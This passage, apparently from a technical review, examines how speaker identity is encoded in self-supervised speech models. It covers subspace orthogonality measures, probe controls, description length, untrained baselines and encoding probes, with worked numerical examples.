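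No one appears to have published a replication of the added-silence test on newer models. The closest recent work is on detecting fake speech. In one standard dataset, genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, so a detector can use the length of the silence to tell them apart. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) therefore examines whether the ranking of WavLM-Base's layers changes when those silences are removed. It is concerned with the length of the silence, which Feng and colleagues kept at a fixed share of each recording.

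Unvoiced sounds such as "s" and "f", which involve no vocal-fold vibration, also carry speaker identity. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, trained a classifier on only these parts of speech. It picked the correct speaker out of 100 for 70.9% of utterances, so recognising a speaker does not require pitch.

How much speech sounds interfere with a speaker probe depends on the angles between the directions in which vectors change with the speaker and those in which they change with the sound. If the two sets of directions were at right angles, a linear probe could ignore the sounds completely.

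### Finding the speaker and phone directions

A direction is a weighted combination of a vector's dimensions and need not match any single neuron. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for such directions in two kinds of model, CPC and APC. Both are trained to predict upcoming frames from earlier ones and use recurrent layers instead of a transformer. They used recordings from LibriSpeech's dev-clean set, with 40 speakers and 39 phones.

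The method first averages all of each speaker's frame vectors, giving one vector per speaker. In the simplified model, this vector is *s* plus the average of *p*ₜ. Over eight minutes of reading, everyone uses a similar mix of sounds, so the average of *p*ₜ is about the same for all 40 speakers, and their vectors differ mainly in *s*. Principal component analysis of the 40 vectors then gives the directions along which speakers differ most. The leading directions span the speaker subspace.

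Liu and colleagues then averaged each phone's frames across all speakers, which largely cancels the differences between voices, and found the phone directions in the same way. Without averaging, principal component analysis of the frames gave no clear pattern.

They measured the overlap between a speaker direction and a phone direction by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. For each of the top 20 speaker directions in the larger CPC model, they took the closest phone direction. The mean cosine was 0.13 and the highest was 0.26, so they describe the subspaces as nearly orthogonal.

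They also averaged the frames for every combination of speaker and phone, which gave 1,560 vectors. Of the 13 directions along which these vectors varied most, ten matched only phone directions and one matched only a speaker direction. The other two matched both, and separated men from women and some sounds from others. So although there were about as many speakers as phones, the phones accounted for much more of the variation.

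Averaging a speaker's frames hides some of what makes their voice distinctive. If someone pronounces "s" unusually and "s" makes up 5% of their frames, their average moves only a twentieth as far as their "s" vectors do. Such a trait may barely affect the speaker directions, even though a probe on single frames could detect it.

Fairly few directions are needed to tell speakers apart. For 251 speakers in LibriSpeech's 100-hour training subset, Liu and colleagues found that 57 of the CPC model's 512 dimensions covered 98% of the variance between speaker averages. Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly in newer models by reducing each utterance's average vector to a few principal components before training a classifier. They first used 20 Mandarin speakers, whose averages can differ along at most 19 directions, so a small number of components was bound to be enough. At the best layer,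 16 components gave 98.3% accuracy for WavLM, 95.8% for wav2vec 2.0 and 93.8% for HuBERT, compared with over 99% for the full vectors. Their result for 98 speakers is more informative. With 32 components, accuracy was still 95.8% at WavLM's layer 0 but only 62.7% at layer 12, where the full vectors gave about 76%.

### How small a cosine has to be

A cosine of 0.13 looks small, but in a space with many dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. For two random directions in *D* dimensions, the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√*D*. Its average absolute value is about

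√(2/π) / √*D* = 0.80 / √512 ≈ 0.035.

Liu and colleagues report the closest of 39 phone directions, so their result should be compared with the largest of 39 random cosines, which averages about 2.4 standard deviations, or 0.11. Random directions would therefore have given almost the same result as the 0.13 they found. The largest of all 780 random cosines would typically be about 0.15, so the observed 0.26 indicates slightly more overlap than chance.

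Random directions in all 512 dimensions may be too strict a comparison, however, because a network's vectors usually vary much more along some dimensions than others. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions, the closest of 39 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.34, and 0.13 would be well below chance. An untrained network with the same architecture is a better baseline because it shows how much overlap the architecture and audio produce without training.

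Comparing single pairs of directions can also miss a large overlap. A speaker direction with a cosine of 0.13 with each of the 39 phone directions would have 39 × 0.13², or 66%, of its squared length inside the phone subspace. The expected share for a random direction is 39/512, or 8%.

### Cumulative Residual Variance

Mohamed and colleagues introduced Cumulative Residual Variance (CRV) to solve this problem. It measures how much of the variance in one set of class averages, *Y*, survives the removal of another set's directions. They take the principal directions of *X* in order of importance and remove them from *Y* one at a time. Removing direction *v* means replacing each vector *y* with *y* − (*y*·*v*)*v*, which leaves nothing along *v*. They then plot the share of *Y*'s variance that remains against the share of *X*'s variance removed so far, and take the area under the curve. This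 amounts to

CRV(*Y* \ *X*) = Σₖ λₖ*r*ₖ,

where λₖ is the share of *X*'s variance along its *k*th direction and *r*ₖ is the share of *Y*'s variance left after the first *k* directions have gone. A CRV of 1 means that the two sets are orthogonal.

Suppose speakers differ along two directions that hold 80% and 20% of their variance, and that 10% of the phone variance lies along the first and 30% along the second. Removing the first direction leaves 90% of the phone variance, and removing both leaves 60%. The CRV is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the 10% and 30% were swapped, the CRV would be 0.68. Overlap therefore lowers the CRV more when it involves the directions along which speakers differ most.

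CRV still needs a baseline. Removing 40 random directions from a 768-dimensional space takes away about 5% of the variance on average, so a CRV above 0.95 would not be remarkable by itself.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore included untrained networks. In an untrained CPC model, the first two speaker directions were strongly aligned with the first two phone directions, and removing the speaker directions left much less of the phone variance than in the trained model. A spectrogram fell between the two. Training clearly made the speaker and phone subspaces more orthogonal in CPC. In all six trained models, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, the phone averages kept most of their variance when the speaker directions were removed.

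The effect of training is smaller in transformers. The untrained HuBERT also reached a fairly high CRV in its last layers, though lower than that of the trained models, so some of the orthogonality seems to come from the architecture. Meng and colleagues found that later layers mix more frames together even without training, which is one possible cause. They suggest that this mixing also explains why speaker identity becomes easier to decode in the later layers of untrained networks.

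Orthogonality was related to how well probes recognise phones, but hardly to how well they recognise speakers. Across the layers of each trained transformer, the rank correlation between phone accuracy and the phone variance left after removing speaker directions was between 0.54 and 0.78. No single model showed a significant correlation between speaker accuracy and the speaker variance left after removing phone directions. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so these correlations rest on fewer independent observations than there are layers.

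How evenly the phone averages spread across directions was a better predictor. To measure this, Mohamed and colleagues calculated the CRV of a set with respect to itself, which works out at

(1 − Σₖ λₖ²) / 2.

The measure of how evenly variance is spread across directions is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction, and approaches one half if many directions share it equally. For phones, the rank correlation between this measure and probe accuracy was 0.94 across all models and layers. For speakers, the correlation was significant only in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, the two models whose checkpoints may have been fine-tuned for speech recognition. The geometry of speaker averages is therefore of little use for predicting how well a probe will identify the speaker.

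### Tones and other languages

In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian and colleagues applied CRV to the four wav2vec 2.0 models and five test languages from their probing experiments. The speaker and phone subspaces were largely orthogonal for every combination of model and test language. This changed little from layer to layer, apart from the anomaly at layer 11 of the English model. Neither the pretraining language nor the test language made a clear difference.

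Tones are a harder case because speakers produce them mainly with pitch, which also differs between voices. Mandarin speakers with deep and high voices produce the same four tones, so listeners must judge pitch relative to each speaker's range. Gubian and colleagues found that removing the speaker directions left much of the variance in the tone averages, but less than in the phone averages. The advantage over an untrained network was also smaller for tones than for phones. It was greatest when the model had been pretrained on the tonal language it was tested on, which suggests that pretraining on a language helps a model separate that language's tones from the voice.

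### Do independent properties get orthogonal subspaces?

Liu and colleagues proposed that models place speaker and phone information in orthogonal subspaces because the two vary independently. Any speaker can produce any phone, so a representation that predicts speech well should represent them separately.

Orthogonal directions would have to develop because they make later computations easier, since the independence of *s* and *p* does not require them. Independent *s* and *p* could vary along the same line, and their sum would still be a possible representation, though one that is hard to separate. If the angle between the speaker and phone directions is θ, a weighted sum that ignores the speaker completely keeps a fraction sin θ of the phone signal. This fraction is 50% at 30 degrees, 87% at 60 degrees and 98% at 80 degrees. A model therefore benefits from avoiding strong overlap, but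 gains little from making the directions exactly orthogonal.

Gubian and colleagues tested the hypothesis with tones and phones, which are not fully independent. Some tones occur more often with certain consonants or vowels, and the strength of this dependence varies between languages. They measured it with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for independent properties and 1 when each fully determines the other.

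| Part of the syllable | Mandarin | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Vowel | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| End | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.179 |

The tone and phone subspaces were most orthogonal in Mandarin and least in Thai, as the hypothesis predicts. With only three languages, the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six, and Gubian and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive".

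The averaging could also produce this order. If a tone occurs mostly in syllables that end in certain consonants, the average vector for that tone reflects those consonants too. The tone averages then differ along phone directions, even in a model that represents tones and phones in orthogonal subspaces. This would explain why the order depended mainly on the test language and appeared even in models pretrained on languages without tones. A fairer test would average the vectors for each tone separately for each phone, then combine these averages with equal weight.

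Independence may not be the only reason for orthogonality. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that a single frame's vector contains information about the previous and next sounds as well as the current one. In the last layer of WavLM-Large, the directions for the three positions were roughly orthogonal, even though neighbouring sounds are not independent, since languages allow some sequences and forbid others. Choi and colleagues suggest that the model needs separate directions to encode the order of the sounds. If "voiced" had the same direction in every position, the vector could not show whether the current sound or the previous one was voiced.

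The geometric results may not apply to the silent frames that Feng and colleagues studied, because Liu and colleagues left out frames labelled as silence or noise, and Gubian and colleagues excluded non-speech sounds. To check whether the speaker directions are the same in speech and silence, one could train a speaker probe on speech frames and test it on silent frames from other utterances by the same people. If that probe failed but one trained on silent frames succeeded, the model would be encoding the speaker differently in speech and in silence.

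## From probe accuracy to use by the model: the argument step by step

If a probe can name the speaker from layer 6 of a speech model, speaker identity is decodable there. Getting from that result to the claim that the model uses speaker identity takes several further assumptions:

1. The score reflects the representation, and not what the probe learned during its own training.
2. Pretraining made the speaker readable, and an untrained network would not have done the same.
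3. Where accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the later layer holds more information about the speaker.
4. The probe reads speaker identity itself, and not something that goes along with it.
5. A later computation depends on that information.

Each of these claims can be false even when the probe scores well. Most of the tests for them come from research on text models, where the debate about probing began, so they need some adapting for speech models.

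### Does the score reflect the representation or the probe?

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough parameters and examples it could learn to recognise speakers from anything that preserves the audio, including the raw waveform. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a recurrent text model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

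They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
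|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the probe raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and on the memorisation task by 21.6. The larger probe's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity, but using a much smaller hidden layer did.

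Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe partly looks up each word's usual part of speech.

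A control task needs an item that recurs in the training and test data, as words do. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, finds it unclear how to extend the idea to properties of whole sentences. In speech, the speaker can take the place of the word when the property is a trait such as accent. Suppose a researcher tests an accent probe on new utterances by speakers from the training data, then assigns each speaker a random accent label and trains and tests the probe again. If it scores 92% with the real labels and 90% with the random ones, it mostly recognises speakers and recalls their labels.

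Speaker identification has no such control, because speakers' names are already arbitrary labels and shuffling them among the speakers produces the same task. A researcher could instead give each utterance a random speaker label and put frames from every utterance in both the training and test sets. A probe could then succeed only by recognising utterances. Running this control on layer 12 of wav2vec 2.0 would show how much shared utterances could have contributed to the 94.5% that Shen and colleagues found there.

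A recent variant controls for a known confound more precisely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching with a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For emotion in speech, shuffling the emotion labels among each speaker's utterances would likewise show whether a probe recognises emotion or only each speaker's most frequent label.

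Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the reasoning behind control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a lot of it.

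*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Its probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's results support this challenge, because the same linear probe memorised random labels better from one ELMo layer than from another. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

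### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also includes the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a good probe makes the message shorter.

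Bob does not have the probe at the start, so the two of them train it as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ of them in the first block, the total length is

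*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label),

where the sum runs over all the later labels and *p* comes from the probe trained on the blocks before. A representation that lets the probe learn from few examples gives a short message.

Suppose the data consist of 1,600 utterances by 40 speakers. Encoding the first 100 labels takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.32 bits each, or 532 bits in total. The table shows the average number of bits needed for each later label in two hypothetical layers.

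| Labels sent | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| 201–400 | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| 401–800 | 0.5 bits | 2 bits |
| 801–1,600 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Total, with the first 100 | 1,532 bits | 3,032 bits |

By the last block, the two layers are equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would probably show little difference. But layer B's description length is twice as long because the probe needed many more examples to learn from it.

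In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length separated real tasks from control tasks where accuracy did not. With a large probe on ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real labels took 173. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but description length was always shorter for the real task.

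Description length would suit comparing layers in speech models because it explicitly accounts for how quickly the probe learns. It can still depend on the scale of the vectors, so researchers should rescale them first.

### Simple probes or powerful ones

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which for a speaker *S* and a representation *R* is

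*I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*).

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the speaker before seeing the representation, and *H*(*S* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 40 equally likely speakers, *H*(*S*) is 5.3 bits. If a linear probe has an average cross-entropy of 2 bits per label, the representation carries at least 3.3 bits about the speaker. If a larger probe reduces the cross-entropy to 1 bit, the representation carries at least 4.3 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the true value. A weak probe can only underestimate the information, so Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

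Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mistook singular names ending in *s*, such as "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspect that the probe combined separate cues into a distinction that ELMo does not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall, so using the simpler one would produce more errors.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for powerful probes but acknowledge that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model. It would recover all the information in the vectors of a whole sentence, which under mild assumptions is all the information in the sentence itself, so its results would describe the language instead. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but that researchers lack a good definition of ease.

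For speech models, the choice of probe depends on the question. A powerful probe is better for testing whether any trace of the speaker remains, while a linear probe is better for testing whether speaker identity is available in a simple form. The simple form matters because the next layer's self-attention begins by taking weighted sums of the vector's components, so the layer can easily pick up linearly readable information, although this does not show that it does. Belinkov mentions the compromise of reporting accuracy for probes of several sizes.

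The choice has large effects. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, trained two networks for speaker verification on top of nine frozen speech models. One used the older x-vector design, and the other used the newer ECAPA-TDNN, which had about 30% more parameters. The table gives equal error rates on VoxCeleb, with each model's rank in brackets. The spectrogram figures come from a longer version of the paper, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023).

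| Input | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM-Large | 2.98% (1) | 1.77% (2) |
| WavLM-Base-Plus | 3.74% (2) | 1.76% (1) |
| HuBERT-Base | 4.50% (3) | 2.40% (3) |
| data2vec Large | 4.89% (4) | 2.67% (4) |
| HuBERT-Large | 5.20% (5) | 3.84% (9) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 5.29% (6) | 2.82% (5) |
| data2vec Base | 5.43% (7) | 3.75% (8) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5.69% (8) | 3.17% (7) |
| DistilHuBERT | 9.10% (9) | 2.85% (6) |
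| Spectrogram | 9.28% | 3.41% |

HuBERT-Large drops from fifth place to last, while DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT-Base, rises from last to sixth. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.75. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since Zaiem and colleagues report only one result for each combination.

In the last row, the nine speech models beat spectrograms by an average of 4.1 percentage points with the x-vector network, but by only 0.6 points with ECAPA-TDNN, where two of the models do worse than spectrograms. Much of the ability to recognise speakers is therefore in the network on top. The test compares people held out of training, so memorisation of particular voices can't explain this. The ECAPA-TDNN networks also had a lower error rate on recordings of Chinese celebrities, which neither kind of network had trained on (17.3% against 19.3%).

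Removing the trained network changes the models' ranking again. The longer paper compares recordings directly by the cosine similarity of their vectors, giving more weight to the early layers. HuBERT-Large then ranks first, although it ranked last with ECAPA-TDNN. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two sets of results is about zero.

With both probe networks, the learned layer weights for speaker verification favoured the lower layers in all four Base models. Layer weights are imperfect evidence, but the general location of speaker information seems to depend less on the probe than the ranking of models does.

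### Did training put the information there?

A network with random weights also transforms its input, and a probe may be able to identify the speaker from the result. Researchers therefore need to compare a pretrained network's score with an untrained baseline before attributing the score to pretraining. Mohamed and colleagues made this comparison using single frames and found that speaker accuracy in untrained networks rises with depth.

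They suggest, as a speculation, that later layers take in more context, so that each frame's vector comes to resemble an average over the utterance. The architecture makes this plausible. With random weights, self-attention has little reason to prefer one frame to another, so it adds something close to the average of all frames to each vector. In the simplified model where a frame's vector is *s* + *p*ₜ, with *s* for the speaker and *p*ₜ for the sound, the average over a long utterance is close to *s*. If a layer adds a randomly transformed copy of this average,

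*x*ₜ → *x*ₜ + *W*(average of all frames) ≈ *s* + *p*ₜ + *Ws*,

the speaker's part of the vector grows and the part due to the current sound does not. Each further layer adds more of the same.

If this explanation is right, the phoneme being spoken should not become easier to decode with depth. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) reports this result for a different transformer, a speech recogniser that takes spectrograms as input. With random weights, its phoneme scores for single frames stayed flat from layer to layer. But in recurrent networks with random weights, phoneme scores rose with depth, probably because these networks mix each frame mainly with the frames just before it, which often belong to the same sound.

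Limiting both the attention and the wide convolution of an untrained HuBERT to about a tenth of a second could test the averaging explanation. If averaging causes the rise, speaker accuracy should then stay nearly flat.

Chrupała and colleagues also show that a probe's score can be misleading without this baseline. In a recurrent network trained to match images with spoken captions, a phoneme probe on single frames did almost as well with random weights as with trained ones. When they pooled the vectors over each utterance and used a probe to predict which phonemes occurred in it, the trained network did clearly better. They recommend always reporting results for untrained networks, and using both single frames and pooled vectors.

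Pooling may have the opposite effect for speaker identity. Averaging over an utterance tends to hide which sounds occurred but preserves the constant traits of a voice, and an untrained network carries those traits into the average quite well. An untrained baseline is therefore especially important in studies that identify speakers from utterance averages.

That baseline can change what we conclude from a probe's score. A probe may do far better than chance on the late layers of Mohamed and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec models, but it does worse there than on an untrained network, so training has made the speaker harder to identify from those layers.

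However, matching the baseline does not prove that training had no effect. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through recurrent layers with random weights, and probes on the output reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one, so the probes probably relied on different information. Voita and Titov found a similar gap with description length. Accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% for a random one, but the labels took 53% more bits to encode with the random layer. A comparison with an untrained speech model would be more informative if it also reported description length and used several sets of random weights.

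### Does rising accuracy mean more information?

A rise in probe accuracy between two layers may be noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, recommend collecting enough data to detect the difference of interest. They compare probes with McNemar's test, which considers only the test items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. In the first version of Chiu and colleagues' results, the probe on layer 9 of wav2vec 2.0 Base got five more test utterances right than the probe on layer 3. Even if those five were the only utterances on which the two probes differed, an exact version of this test would give a p-value of 0.06. Any other disagreements would make the evidence weaker.

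If the rise is real, it is tempting to conclude that the network has added information about the speaker. A theorem called the data-processing inequality rules this out for the utterance as a whole. If *R* is computed from *X* alone, then

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*).

The model computes the 249 layer 9 vectors for a five-second utterance from the 249 vectors at layer 8. By the data processing inequality, the layer 9 vectors together can't contain more information about the speaker than the layer 8 vectors or the waveform. Pimentel and colleagues use the same theorem to show that a text model's vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the original sentence.

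Probes on speech models rarely receive all the vectors of an utterance, though, and a single vector from a late layer can carry more information about the speaker than the early-layer vector at the same position. Because of self-attention, frame 100 at layer 1 depends on every frame at layer 0, so the inequality limits its information only to what all those frames contain together.

The same is true of averages, because averaging discards information and the next layer works on the separate frames, not on their average. Suppose one utterance has two frames with the values 1 and 1, and another has 0 and 2. Both average to 1, so a probe on the average can't distinguish them. If the next layer squares each value, the averages become 1 and 2, and a probe can distinguish them. The network has added no information, but the average now preserves a difference that it lost before. This may partly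 explain why tempo is easier to recover from averages of later layers.

A researcher who wants to know whether a layer has changed only the form of the information must therefore give the probe everything the layer contains. For half a second of speech, wav2vec 2.0 Base produces 24 frames, whose concatenated vectors contain 24 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. If the model receives only that half second and a linear probe receives all these numbers, no later layer can hold more speaker information than an earlier one, so any true rise in accuracy must come from a form that the probe can read more easily.

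### Does the probe read identity or something correlated with it?

Shen and colleagues give an example from text. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict the part of speech from the word's identity alone. A high score therefore does not show that the model represents grammatical categories.

Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and others introduced in 2021, addresses this problem by giving the probe the suspected correlate alongside the representation. The useful comparison is between a probe that has the correlate *C* alone and one that has both. Expressed as information, the representation's additional contribution to predicting the speaker is

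*I*(*S*; *R* | *C*) = *H*(*S* | *C*) − *H*(*S* | *C*, *R*).

Suppose average pitch leaves 3.5 bits of uncertainty about which of 40 speakers is talking, and pitch together with layer 6 leaves 1 bit. Layer 6 then adds 2.5 bits about the speaker beyond pitch. If layer 6 added nothing, the probe might only be measuring pitch.

This depends on measuring the correlate accurately. If the software that measures pitch makes errors and layer 6 reflects pitch more accurately, the layer will improve the predictions even if it contains nothing else about the voice. The researcher would then mistake a better measurement of pitch for separate information about identity.

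Conditional probing also can't separate factors that never vary independently. If every speaker has their own microphone, the microphone alone identifies the speaker, so *H*(*S* | *C*) is zero and the formula gives zero for every representation, however well it captures the voice.

It is not always obvious what should count as a mere correlate of speaker identity. Pitch, accent and speaking rate help make a voice recognisable, so a probe that relies on them is still recognising the voice. The microphone is a correlate because it is not part of the voice. Controlling for pitch makes sense if the claim is that a model represents individuals beyond their general vocal traits, but not if the claim is only that it preserves the voice.

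### Does a later computation depend on it?

Suppose all the earlier objections have been answered, and a simple, selective probe can identify speakers from the trained model's representations but not from an untrained network's. The model may still not use this information. Belinkov attributes this gap between probe accuracy and use to how researchers train probes. They train the model on one task, freeze it, and then train the probe on another, so the probe's score does not depend on whether or how the model uses the information.

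Belinkov describes an experiment he published with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in 2021. They built training sets for a text task in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help a model choose the right answer. Probes could still predict the property from models trained on these sets. A model can therefore encode a property that is not useful for the task it was trained on.

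In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so information stays in the vectors unless a later layer removes or overwrites it. Removing harmless information brings no benefit. Speaker information might pass through wav2vec 2.0 in this way.

A similar experiment for speech would pretrain a model on many hours of audio from one person in one studio, then probe it with recordings of 40 other people. Differences between speakers could not have helped this model during pretraining. If a probe could still identify speakers about as accurately from this model as from one pretrained on many voices, probe accuracy on the multi-speaker model would be poor evidence that pretraining rewards encoding speaker identity. The comparison would need equal amounts of pretraining audio and an untrained baseline for both models.

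Low accuracy from a linear probe also doesn't show that the model ignores a property, because a later layer can use information that the probe misses. For example, if a model encoded a property in whether two components of a vector had the same sign, no weighted sum of those components could recover it, but a later layer with a non-linear step could.

Evidence from text models is mixed on how often models use the properties that probes can decode. Belinkov cites work by Charles Lovering and others in which models tended to base their predictions on properties with shorter description lengths. But Alex Tamkin and others found that the layers where probes did best were not always the ones that mattered most during fine-tuning. Experiments that erase a property from a model and observe what changes have also given conflicting results.

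### Used by what?

A claim that a model uses speaker identity is incomplete unless it specifies which later computation uses it. For self-supervised speech models, there are at least three candidates, and some may use speaker identity while others don't.

One possible use of speaker information is in the pretraining task, where it might help the lower layers identify the sounds around the hidden frames. Testing this requires changing the speaker information at some layer, without changing anything else, and measuring whether the model predicts hidden frames less accurately.

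For a speech recogniser built by fine-tuning a pretrained model, the output to watch is the text. The recogniser might use speaker information in its early layers to adjust to the voice, but not use it in later ones. Because fine-tuning changes the transformer layers, an experiment on either the recogniser or the pretrained model can't settle how the other uses speaker information.

The third is a classifier attached to the model from outside, such as a speaker-verification system built on WavLM. This system uses the speaker information in WavLM's layers and would fail without it. But a speaker probe is also an outside classifier. If use by an outside classifier counted as use by the model, every successful probe would show that the model uses speaker information, and that claim would mean only that the information can be decoded.

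The same information could therefore matter to the pretraining task, make no difference to the text a recogniser produces, and be essential to a verification system. Researchers can establish which of these is true only through experiments that change the information inside the model. For the first two, they can use a probe's score at most as a guide to where to look.

Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to justify, but that better controls allow relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted. To test whether the model uses the property, he recommends intervening in the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues urge similar caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of what activations contain,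 but say that researchers still need to consider carefully what follows from the presence of information in a network.

### Questions that decodability does answer

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Shen and colleagues give privacy as an example. Suppose a company deletes its customers' recordings and keeps only the vectors from layer 12 of a speech model, believing that these no longer reveal who was speaking. If a probe can identify the speakers from the vectors, the company is wrong, even if the model never uses speaker identity.

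Several of the usual precautions do not apply when the question is whether an attacker could identify the speaker. An attacker would use the most powerful classifier available, so researchers should too. A leak still matters if the probe has low selectivity or if an untrained network reveals the speaker just as well. Even a probe that recognises a customer's microphone instead of their voice identifies the customer, as long as the attacker has other recordings from the same device. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because a stronger classifier or more training data might still succeed.

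Choosing a layer for a practical system is another such question, because an engineer who wants to recognise speakers from a frozen model needs to know which layer works best, not why. Zaiem and colleagues' results suggest that she should compare layers and models using the kind of classifier she intends to deploy, since a different one may rank them differently. She should also compare them using the amount of training data she will have. If she will have only five utterances from each speaker, a layer from which a classifier can learn with few examples may be a better choice than one that gives the highest accuracy with hundreds.

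## Measuring how much speaker identity contributes to a representation

Speaker and phone probes have different numbers of classes and different baselines, so their accuracies do not show which property accounts for more of a representation. Shen and colleagues measure this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It predicts a frame's vector from known facts about the frame, such as who is speaking and which sound they are making. They then leave out one kind of fact and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* explains that encoding models predict brain activity from features of a stimulus, and decoding models do the reverse.

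### Predicting the vector from known features

Shen and colleagues describe each frame with five sets of features. The acoustic set has 25 measurements of the sound around that moment, including loudness, pitch and formants. The phonetic set gives the estimated probability of each phone. The speaker set has one column for each person, with a 1 for whoever is speaking and 0 for everyone else. The fourth set describes the word's grammatical role, and the fifth represents the word as a list of 100 numbers.

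Ridge regression then predicts all 768 numbers in the frame's vector as weighted sums of these features. On held-out frames, the researchers calculate the unexplained variance,

UV = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖² = 1 − *R*²,

where *x* is the actual vector, *x̂* the predicted one and *x̄* the average vector. A value of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means that the features predict no better than the average does. To find the speaker's contribution, they refit the regression without the speaker columns and subtract the original UV from the new one.

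Suppose Ann and Ben each say "a" and "s", and the representation is a single number. The table shows its value in each frame and the best predictions from three sets of features. For simplicity, the example omits the ridge penalty and uses the same four frames for fitting and testing.

| Frame | Actual value | Speaker and phone | Phone only | Speaker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, "a" | 13 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
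| Ann, "s" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben, "a" | 7 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Ben, "s" | −1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 4 | 20 | 104 |
| Unexplained variance | | 3.3% | 16.7% | 86.7% |

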